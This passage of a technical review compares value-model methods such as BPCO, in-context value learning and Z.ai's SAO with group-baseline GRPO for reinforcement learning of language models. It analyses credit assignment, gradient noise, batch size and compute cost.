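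VAPO's other results can't fill this gap. The paper removed seven components one at a time, and the losses ranged from 5 to 49 points. These losses add up to 123 points, but the full recipe is only 55 points better than plain PPO. The components evidently depend on one another, so the loss from removing one doesn't measure what it would contribute alone.

### BPCO, one component at a time

Qi and colleagues built their recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), in steps that are easier to interpret. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, so failure to do so suggests a flaw in the training method.

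PPO at λ = 1 failed this test. Its reward rose and then collapsed because PPO's clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. DPPO, which limits the absolute change instead, trained stably with the same kind of value model. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, and Qi and colleagues used that setting to find out what was wrong with the value model.

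Their first repair was to keep predictions within the possible range. An ordinary value model can output any number, even when rewards are only 0 or 1. If its prediction jumps from 0.6 to 1.8, bootstrapping credits a token with +1.2, more than any token can really contribute. BPCO passes the raw output $z$ through

$$V_\phi = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This stabilised training at λ = 0.99.

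The second fix was to train the value model on final rewards while keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy. With bootstrapped targets, the value model was largely predicting its own earlier predictions, so its explained variance rose almost to 1 even though training was unstable. Training it on final rewards made the policy improve faster and more steadily.

The third was to stop normalising advantages. Much PPO software subtracts the mean advantage of a batch and divides by the standard deviation. When the policy is nearly perfect, the remaining advantages may be around 0.01 and mostly error, and the division inflates them to about 1. Without normalisation, the training reward was similar and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher. Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, but this objection is weaker because a constant baseline hardly changes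 the average update.

With these repairs in place, they compared three settings of λ for the policy:

- λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but AIME accuracy peaked early and then declined.
- λ = 1 avoided the decline and learned more slowly.
- The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 learned faster than λ = 1 with less of the decline.

This comparison isolates the use of predictions for credit, and it found that bootstrapping sped up learning. At α = 0.4, the final reward keeps about 8% of its weight at the first token, so most of the credit for early tokens came from the value model. But conditions were unusually easy for the value model. Training ran for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 responses and covered each problem about a thousand times, and a value model can learn a lot about the typical mistakes on a problem with that much repetition.

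### BPCO against a group baseline

Qi and colleagues then used larger training sets to compare BPCO with Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both methods used DPPO's limit and the same number of responses per round, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses to each prompt and BPCO sampled one.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 40,000 problems, BPCO scored higher than Dr. GRPO on both training reward and AIME 2025. It also scored higher with one of two models that have 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and matched Dr. GRPO with the other. On open-ended prompts that another model scored against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

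These results don't show whether the value model helped by crediting tokens or by reducing noise. BPCO differs from Dr. GRPO in its baseline and its use of bootstrapping, and it covers 16 times as many prompts in each round. It also uses more compute for the same number of responses, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge, because it has to run and train a second network.

How well a value model works depends heavily on the details of the method. An otherwise identical method with unbounded predictions and normalised advantages did worse than BPCO in every setting. On one of the 30-billion-parameter models, its AIME accuracy stopped improving after 100 steps. Someone who tested only that version would have concluded that value models don't work at this scale.

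Privileged information had mixed effects. On the small problem set, the reference answer made the policy learn faster but made its AIME accuracy peak earlier. On the larger set, it improved both learning speed and final accuracy. Official solutions helped modestly, although only 7,300 of the problems had them. Showing the value model the scoring rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy.

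Another recent method is harder to interpret. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) averages the predictions of two small value models, each trained on half of the responses to every prompt. Two 1.7-billion-parameter value models could guide a 14-billion-parameter policy, and the method beat ordinary PPO by about 3 points.

In one test with heavy data reuse, skipping the policy update at the 20% of positions where the two value models agreed most added about 6 points. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy learns little from such positions. If so, skipping them reduces noise without having to decide which tokens deserve credit. Better value estimates may also have contributed to the overall gain.

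### In-context value learning

The strongest result for token-level credit comes from Manvi and colleagues, whose value model takes as input other responses to the same prompt, each marked with its reward. These make the value easier to predict at the start and end of a response. At the start, the value is close to the average reward of the other responses. At the end, it follows from whether matching answers succeeded. In between, the model can compare the partial response with attempts whose rewards are given.

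In the die problem, an ordinary value model would have to detect by itself that 1/6 + 1/6 counts the double six twice. The in-context model might have eight other attempts that contain the same sum, seven of them marked 0, so it could lower its prediction without detecting the mistake.

Manvi and colleagues generated 32 responses to each training prompt with Qwen3-1.7B and trained a value model of the same size on them. Its loss on new problems fell by roughly 10% each time they doubled the number of responses supplied. Supplying other responses also helped more than supplying the correct answer, which identifies success but doesn't show how this policy tends to behave.

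They checked predictions at nine points in each of 16 responses by sampling eight continuations from every point. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Part of the response | Ordinary value model | In-context value model |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ordinary value model's error in the middle third is very high, given that predicting 0.5 everywhere could never give a squared error above 0.25. Chance may have played a part with so few responses, but the ordinary model was a weak baseline. In one example, the in-context model's prediction dropped well before the wrong final answer, when the policy wrote that cos β − sin β equals 1/2 instead of 0.

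For the policy experiment, Manvi and colleagues trained the value model once and froze it. They took one response to each of 1,024 prompts, stored the value model's predictions for each response, and trained the policy on those responses with PPO. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
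| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, in-context value model, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary value model, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
| PPO, in-context value model, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

At λ = 0.99, the in-context value model made little difference, and at λ = 0, the ordinary value model left the policy hardly better than before training. Combining the in-context value model with λ = 0 beat GRPO by 10 points on AIME 2025. The in-context value model had the same information at both settings, so the extra information can't explain the 13-point gap between them, and how PPO used the predictions must have mattered.

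At λ = 0.99, an early token's credit in a long response comes almost entirely from changes in the value model's predictions over roughly the next 100 tokens. Manvi and colleagues are therefore wrong, for long responses, to interpret this setting as relying mostly on the observed reward, with the value model as a baseline. At λ = 0, the credit comes only from the change across the token itself. Their experiment thus compares credit based on one token with credit based on roughly 100, and it includes no run at λ = 1 to show what the in-context model would achieve purely as a baseline.

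Blurring adds noise even when the values are exact, and the set-up was sensitive to noise. Each update used only eight responses, and two passes over the data gave 256 updates. Larger batches would average out more of the noise for every method, which might narrow the gap between them.

The method also used more data than its 1,024 online responses. Its value model was trained on a large collection of graded responses and could take up to 31 other responses as input for each of the 1,024 prompts, or about 32,000 in total. GRPO used only its 1,024 responses. Imitating the successful responses in the whole collection gave only 13.0% on AIME 2025, so more data wasn't enough by itself, but Manvi and colleagues didn't run GRPO on the larger collection.

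The results cover one small model and maths problems with 0/1 rewards. In ordinary training the policy keeps changing, so the value model would need fresh responses as input and probably further training. It would also need several graded responses to every prompt, and value models are attractive partly because they usually avoid that requirement when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute.

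## How batch size, task length and compute change the answer

Developers who can generate thousands of responses per update can average out much of the noise that a good value model removes, so they may need a value model less than Manvi and colleagues did with eight. Most published comparisons can't show this because each uses a single batch size. VAPO updated its policy on 512 responses at a time, and Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization, a method for agents, used 128. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI therefore trained more than 1,200 policies, 96 of them language models, and varied the batch size, task length and reliance on the value model.

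### The experiments

PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same number of responses per update and maximised the same objective. This objective replaces PPO's usual clipping with a rule that excludes a token if its probability under the new policy is less than half, or more than five times, its probability when it was sampled. The two methods differed in how they calculated advantages and in how many responses they sampled per prompt, which was usually 16 for GRPO and one for PPO.

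| | Control tasks | Maths | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens and 64 turns |
| Responses per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were HalfCheetah and Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it. Both simulators normally give a reward at every step. Wei and colleagues added these rewards up and gave the policy only the total at the end, scaled to between 0 and 1, to imitate an outcome reward. In the terminal tasks, an agent types commands into an isolated computer, and hidden tests check the computer's final state.

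Wei and colleagues set PPO's λ by the length-dependent rule, with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. When α is 0.1, which they call heavy bootstrapping, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00005 at the first token of a long response. With lighter bootstrapping, the weight is 0.14 when α is 0.5 and 0.51 when α is 1.5. They always trained the value model to predict final rewards. For the language tasks, they also trained it in advance and gave it privileged information: the reference answer and a solution in maths, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks.

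### Why the better method can change with the batch

Optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of a gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare only directions. They describe each method by two numbers. The first is its *alignment* $c$, the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The second is the noise scale $\nu$, calculated from the method's own average gradient even if that is biased.

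The gradient from a batch of $B$ responses is the method's average gradient $\mu$ plus noise that averages to zero. The noise adds $\nu\lVert\mu\rVert^2/B$ to the mean squared length, which becomes $\lVert\mu\rVert^2(1+\nu/B)$. The component along the true gradient is still $c\lVert\mu\rVert$ on average. Dividing this component by the typical length gives the expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true one:

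$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch brings the alignment closer to $c$ but never above it. Bootstrapping from an imperfect value model lowers $c$, and no amount of data makes up for that. For GRPO, $c$ is 1 if it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but there is more noise to average out.

In an invented case, PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. The expected cosines are:

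| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Write $c_P$ for PPO's alignment, and $\nu_P$ and $\nu_G$ for the noise scales of PPO and GRPO. With GRPO's alignment at 1, setting the two expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - \nu_P}{1 - c_P^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 400 - 100}{1 - 0.64} \approx 433.$$

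If both noise scales were ten times as large, the crossover would move to about 4,330 responses. So if longer tasks are noisier, they should favour PPO over a wider range of batch sizes. Lighter bootstrapping also moves the crossover to a larger batch size. With an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 200, PPO stays ahead up to about 1,650 responses, and beyond that GRPO leads by at most 0.05 in cosine.

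At λ = 1 the value model is only a baseline, so PPO's alignment is 1 as well. If the baseline reduces noise at all, PPO stays ahead at every batch size, but its margin shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, and a real experiment with large batches would show no clear difference.

### Results on language models

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The untrained model scored 20.0.

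| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The results follow the pattern the formula predicts. The best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat PPO with heavy bootstrapping and tied with the two versions with lighter bootstrapping.

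But PPO's lead at the smallest batches probably has other causes. Its value model was trained in advance on 3,200 responses, as many as GRPO saw in its entire run at a batch size of 4. At that size, GRPO also had only two responses to each of two problems. Two responses to the same problem get the same reward at least half the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from them. Wei and colleagues also tuned the value model's learning rate but used the same policy learning rate throughout. A noisier method may do better with smaller steps, because successive steps then average out some of the noise.

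PPO might also have done better at large batch sizes with a different recipe. Wei and colleagues' version normalised advantages over the batch and put no bounds on the value model's predictions. Qi and colleagues found that a version with both features did worse than one without them. Removing the privileged information changed PPO's average over the five benchmarks by at most 0.3 points.

PPO's lead was larger on the terminal tasks, at batch sizes that developers use in practice. The table shows the average score on two benchmarks. The untrained agent scored 18.0.

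| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Each score comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much scores vary between runs. The largest lead, for α = 1.5 at 512 responses, was 5.9 points, but it was only 0.8 points on held-out tasks of the kind used in training. Still, both versions of PPO were ahead of GRPO on both kinds of test at the two smaller batch sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. At 2,048 responses, GRPO had caught up on the benchmarks and was slightly ahead on the held-out tasks.

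Every run in a setting made the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also trained on more data. A run with 2,048 responses per update trained on 16 times as many responses in total as a run with 128. GRPO may therefore have caught up partly because the extra data brought all the methods closer to the limit of what this model could learn from these tasks, and not only because larger batches made its gradients less noisy.

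### Longer control tasks

The control tasks are a better test of task length because Wei and colleagues could change it without changing anything else. The table shows how PPO and GRPO compared as the batch grew. "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at 256 responses and at every larger size tested.

| Task | Actions | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
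| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | tie at 65,536 | tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | tie at 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

In Pendulum with heavy bootstrapping, the crossover moved from 4 responses to 65,536 as the task grew from 5 actions to 200. Those are the smallest and largest batches tested, so the true range could be wider. The five-action task was also so easy that GRPO scored within 0.001 as well with 4 responses as with 4,096, which left a value model almost nothing to improve.

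Wei and colleagues made 16 comparisons between GRPO and lightly bootstrapped PPO, including those on language tasks. GRPO did better in six, all on control tasks of 5 or 25 actions.

Wei and colleagues also measured alignment and noise directly in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. They calculated $c$ and $\nu$ from large batches and used the formula to predict the cosine at smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum, so the formula describes a single gradient well.

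In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's. Its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons, and in the other 24 the value model made the gradient worse in both respects. GRPO's noise scale rose with the length of the task, as expected:

| Actions | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

But noise can't explain the whole shift in the crossovers. As Pendulum lengthened from 25 to 200 actions, its noise scale rose by only a fifth, but the crossover with heavy bootstrapping moved from 256 responses to 65,536. Most of that shift must come from changes in alignment, or from differences that build up over thousands of updates, which the formula doesn't cover.

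In the control tasks, PPO's value model also received the reward accumulated so far, which the policy didn't see. Halfway through a 200-action episode, much of the final score is already settled, and PPO can subtract that part while GRPO can't. Language model tasks such as coding rarely provide a running total like this, so the control tasks may exaggerate how much a value model helps as tasks get longer.

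### Crediting steps or reducing noise

As a control, Wei and colleagues also ran PPO at λ = 1, which uses the value model only as a baseline. Its average score stayed within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, so the light bootstrapping at α = 1.5 worked no better than a baseline alone in these tasks. Wei and colleagues conclude that value models can extract more from each trajectory by assigning credit to individual steps, but this result suggests that lower noise was enough to explain the value model's benefit.

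The language-model experiments did not include λ = 1. The nearest substitute is to compare the two lighter settings, α = 0.5 and α = 1.5, because α = 0.5 relies more on predicted changes in value. In maths, α = 0.5 scored 1.5 points higher at a batch size of 4 and 0.9 points higher at 16, both slightly less than two standard errors. In the terminal tasks, α = 0.5 did better on the benchmarks at 128 responses and worse at 512, while on held-out tasks it did worse at 128 and better at 512. These comparisons don't show whether predicted changes in value gave useful credit.

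Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, found a similar crossover in HalfCheetah. Instead of training a value model as PPO does, their method uses the group's average return from the same time step onward as its baseline. It scored lower than PPO with 4 parallel simulations (1,032 against 1,346), but higher with 16 (1,000 against 736) and with 128 (2,774 against 1,517).

PPO's score nearly halved when it had four times as much data, which suggests that its settings suited small batches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a crossover exists than of where it occurs. De Oliveira and colleagues found PPO well ahead on walking robots, but their main comparison used eight parallel simulations, so their result comes from the range where a value model is most likely to help.

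### What a larger batch costs

If GRPO needs only a larger batch to match PPO, the choice depends on what larger batches cost. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, developed the standard way to think about this. Reaching a given performance takes at least $S_{\min}$ updates, however large the batch, and at least $E_{\min}$ examples, however small the batch. In between, their model gives

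$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$ is the *critical batch size*. At this size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch a quarter as large needs only 1.25 times the minimum number of examples but five times the minimum number of updates. With four times the critical size, these figures are reversed.

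McCandlish and colleagues predicted that the critical batch size would be close to the noise scale if developers tuned the step size for each batch. They expected noise scales to be larger in complex reinforcement learning tasks, partly because of the credit assignment problem. OpenAI reported that the best batch sizes for the Atari game Pong and five-a-side Dota differed by a factor of more than 10,000.

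In this model, when batches are small, an unbiased value model that halves the noise scale halves the number of responses needed. When batches are very large, it barely reduces the number of responses, because the number of updates is already near its minimum.

For language models, how much a larger batch reduces progress per response depends heavily on the learning rate. When noise dominates the gradient estimate, its expected cosine with the true gradient grows with the square root of the batch size. If the step length grows at the same rate, progress per update is proportional to the batch size, so progress per response stays constant.

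Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested this rule in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on maths problems using GRPO with one update per batch. For batches of 512 to 8,192 responses, the learning curves were nearly the same when plotted against the total number of responses. With batches of 16,384, reaching the target accuracy took 1.6 times as many responses.

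Larger batches also save time, because hardware generates text more efficiently when it works on many responses at once. On the same machines, training with 8,192 responses per update reached the target 29% sooner than training with 1,024. But when Li, Wang and colleagues increased the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without raising the learning rate, they needed 67% more responses.

GRPO caught up with lightly bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 2,048 responses or fewer in both of Wei and colleagues' language settings. If the Tencent result carries over, batches of that size don't waste responses, and a developer training a model on short maths tasks loses little by using GRPO. But Wei and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate fixed, so their large-batch runs may have used responses inefficiently. Their tables compare the two methods at each batch size but don't show which batch size makes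 the best use of a fixed number of responses.

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that larger batches seemed to use generated responses less efficiently. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO and took eight updates on each batch. Increasing the batch size from 512 to 4,096 responses multiplied the total number of responses needed to reach 15% accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3, even though they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The increase was largest at the highest learning rates.

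They estimate that the critical batch size fell from about 9,300 responses to 1,900 as the learning rate rose tenfold. They attribute this to larger batches covering the same distance in fewer, longer steps, which lose more progress where the training objective curves.

Li, Quan and colleagues also measured a noise scale above 60,000 responses after the first few updates, which is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' explanation of their maths results. Suppose GRPO's noise scale in those maths experiments was also 60,000, and PPO's alignment was 0.8. Under the formula, GRPO could overtake PPO at about 1,000 responses only if the two methods' cosines differed by less than 1% at batch sizes of 4 and 16. Such a small difference could hardly produce PPO's clear lead at those sizes.

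The two studies used different models, and the noise scale may have been much lower in Wei and colleagues' runs. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ only in the control tasks, so their explanation of the language results is untested. Much of the maths pattern may have arisen because the value model was trained in advance, GRPO used small groups, and the large-batch runs used more data.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

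PPO can use every response in a batch on a different prompt, while GRPO needs several responses to each. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) argues that spreading responses over more prompts makes the gradient less noisy. With $m$ responses per prompt and $B$ in total, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2 + m\,\sigma_b^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the average gradients of different prompts. If the two are equal, using 16 responses per prompt instead of one makes the total variance 8.5 times as large. If the variance between prompts is only 1% of the variance within them, it adds about 15%.

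GRPO seems closer to the second case. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that most of the noise comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The total number of responses therefore matters much more than how developers divide them among prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues got similar learning curves with 8 and 16 responses per prompt when the total was the same.

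In their maths setting, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's cosine with groups of 16 was within 0.02 of its cosine at the best group size they measured. GRPO's need for groups therefore probably explains little of PPO's lead at moderate batch sizes, though it may matter when the batch contains only a few responses.

Bansal and colleagues also found that reusing responses for later updates substantially raises the critical batch size. Developers who do this can use larger batches before they start to waste responses, which makes it easier to train without a value model.

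### GPU-hours

A value model has to reduce the number of responses needed by enough to offset its own computation. Wei and colleagues estimated the compute used by each language run in Nvidia H100 hours, counting generating text, training both networks and copying new weights to the machines that generate text.

In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update scored 33.8 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. The PPO figure excludes training the value model beforehand, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Including that training for a single agent would bring PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

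At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO and PPO had tied scores, but GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute. A value model in this setting therefore saves compute overall if it reduces the number of responses needed by more than about 18% to 29%. Going from 512 responses per update to 128 reduced the number of responses by 75%.

In maths, GRPO reached the highest average score of any run, 48.3, at 1,024 responses per update, and that run used less compute than every run with a larger batch. PPO with heavy bootstrapping was among the most compute-efficient choices at small batch sizes, but it was also the version of PPO that fell behind at large ones. A developer who chose it for a small experiment and then increased the batch size would do worse than with GRPO.

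The terminal estimates don't include the cost of the CPUs that run the agents' sandboxes. That cost grows with the number of responses, as do payments for outside tools and for language models that grade the results. Including these costs would strengthen the case for PPO at small batches and reduce GRPO's percentage saving at large ones.

The size of the value model also matters. Wei and colleagues built theirs on the same network as the policy and didn't test smaller ones. OpenAI (for InstructGPT) and Liu and colleagues used value models much smaller than their largest policies. If a small value model reduces noise nearly as well as a large one, PPO could keep its compute advantage at larger batch sizes than these estimates suggest.

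## Long agent tasks with one attempt per prompt

Wei and colleagues could run 16 attempts at each terminal task for GRPO. Such groups are harder to use on longer tasks, and in 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai stopped using them for its agent training. It had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but trained GLM-5.2 with a value model and one attempt per prompt. According to Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token, and supports a context of a million tokens.

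### Why groups are awkward for long tasks

Attempts at the same agent task can differ greatly in length. One attempt might fix a bug in five turns, while another reads files and reruns tests for two hundred. If training waits for every attempt in a batch, most of the hardware sits idle until the slowest one ends. Idle hardware is expensive in large training runs. Lambert lists a 2026 model, Beam, whose developers ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks.

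*Asynchronous* training avoids the idle time by generating attempts continuously and updating the policy as they arrive. GRPO is poorly suited to this because it can't compute an advantage until the whole group has finished. Suppose one attempt in ten takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes. Then 57% of groups of eight contain a slow attempt and take two hours. If the policy changes every ten minutes, the quick attempts in those groups are 11 versions out of date when training uses them.

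Training code corrects for this with the usual probability ratio, but *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction is incomplete. The ratio at a token adjusts for how likely the current policy is to choose that token, but not for how often it reaches the text before it, or for what the old policy did afterwards. In the die problem, attempts by an old policy that rarely caught its false sum would give that step an average advantage of −0.20. The right figure might be −0.01 if the current policy has learned to catch nearly all such mistakes.

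Another difficulty is that the isolated computers agents work on sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the agent, and those attempts have to be discarded. When Z.ai trained GLM-5 with groups of attempts, it replaced the crashed attempts with copies of valid ones if more than half of the group was valid, and otherwise discarded the whole group. If four attempts in a group of eight crashed, the four valid ones would therefore be discarded too.

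According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai changed GLM-5.2's training because the tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made rewards hard to average. When an agent's context fills up, the software replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from there, so one attempt becomes several training examples. If one attempt succeeds in a single piece and another fails after seven, the average reward is 0.5 by attempt and 0.125 by piece.

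Averaging by attempt would still be valid, since the final reward applies to every piece, but the average is a poor baseline late in a task. The sixth piece may start from a summary of nearly finished work or of work that has gone badly wrong, and no other attempt in the group starts from that summary. A value model can make a separate prediction for each summary.

An agent that answers a customer or sends a real email gets only one attempt, because it can't return to the same starting point. Step-level methods such as GiGPO and ProVer don't help here, since they also compare several attempts at one task. But training on single attempts doesn't strictly require a value model. FlashREINFORCE uses the mean reward of the whole batch as its baseline instead.

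### How SAO trains on single attempts

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li, Tang and Dong, July 2026) describes SAO, the method behind GLM-5.2. In SAO, each attempt becomes available for training as soon as it ends. A batch contains 128 attempts, each at a different prompt, whereas the paper's GRPO runs used eight attempts at each of 16 prompts.

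SAO also ignores a token during training if its current probability, divided by the probability recorded when the agent wrote it, falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 for maths, 0.2 to 4 for coding). Unlike PPO's one-sided limit, this also drops a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen too far. The filter doesn't require a value model, and Hou and colleagues also tested it with GRPO.

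The rest of the recipe tries to make the value model good enough to replace the group:

- The value model trains on a large set of attempts before the policy starts to change.
- It then takes two updates for each policy update, so that its predictions keep up with the policy.
- Its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stay frozen. Only the mixture-of-experts layers train. Hou and colleagues found that most of the instability in value-model training came from the attention layers.
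- Its training target is the final reward, while the policy's advantages use the length-dependent λ with α = 1.5.

The last change concerns tool output, which needs no credit because the policy didn't write it. SAO therefore jumps from the end of one action to the start of the next. For the last token of an action, the one-step difference is

$$\delta = V_\phi(s_{\text{next}}) - V_\phi(s_{\text{last}}),$$

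where $s_{\text{last}}$ is the text before that token and $s_{\text{next}}$ is the text before the next action, including the tool's reply. This matters because GAE shrinks the weight of later differences by λ at every token. With λ = 0.9999, a tool reply of 5,000 tokens would reduce the weight of everything after it by 39%. SAO applies λ only once across the reply.

Hou and colleagues' further claim that skipping the reply filters out the randomness of the environment is only partly true. Skipping it removes the value model's predictions at individual tool tokens, but the model still reads the reply when it predicts the value at the next action. Suppose an agent sends a sensible search query from a position worth 0.5, and the results raise the value to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2 with equal probability. The same query then gets a credit of +0.3 or −0.3, depending on which results come back.

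Bai and colleagues prove that this luck averages to zero but adds variance to the update. Even perfect token-level credit is therefore noisier with unpredictable tools than in plain text generation.

### SAO against GRPO

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. On SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software and tests check the result, the model solved 23.0% of the 500 tasks before training. GRPO with the token filter raised this to 27.0%, and SAO raised it to 29.8%. SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 tasks, which could be chance if each model was evaluated only once.

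The maths results are clearer. The model could run Python while it reasoned, and Hou and colleagues averaged each score over 4 or 16 evaluations.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | 67.7 |
| GRPO with the token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 79.6 |
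| SAO with the token filter only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 80.9 |
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 83.6 |

The token filter accounted for three quarters of the 16-point gap between plain GRPO and SAO. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores are from before that point. The filtered runs could continue for far longer. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping training stable.

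That leaves SAO 4.0 points ahead of GRPO with the filter. The two methods performed about equally for the first 400 updates. The fourth row of the table is apparently SAO without its refinements to value-model training. If so, switching from groups to single attempts with a simpler value model added 1.3 points, and the refinements added another 2.7.

### Which part of SAO helped

SAO differs from filtered GRPO in at least three ways. Its data are fresher, its batches cover eight times as many prompts, and its advantages vary from token to token. Hou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table repeats the filtered GRPO scores for comparison.

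| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One value-model update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Value model with all layers training | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with the token filter | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Plain VAPO, without the filter | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of a prompt's last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Removing either the second value-model update or the frozen attention layers lowers SAO's average on these two benchmarks to almost exactly that of filtered GRPO. The value model's quality evidently matters, and a slightly worse one would have shown no advantage over a group baseline. But one removal lowered scores mainly on AIME and the other mainly on BeyondAIME, which suggests that some of these differences are noise between training runs.

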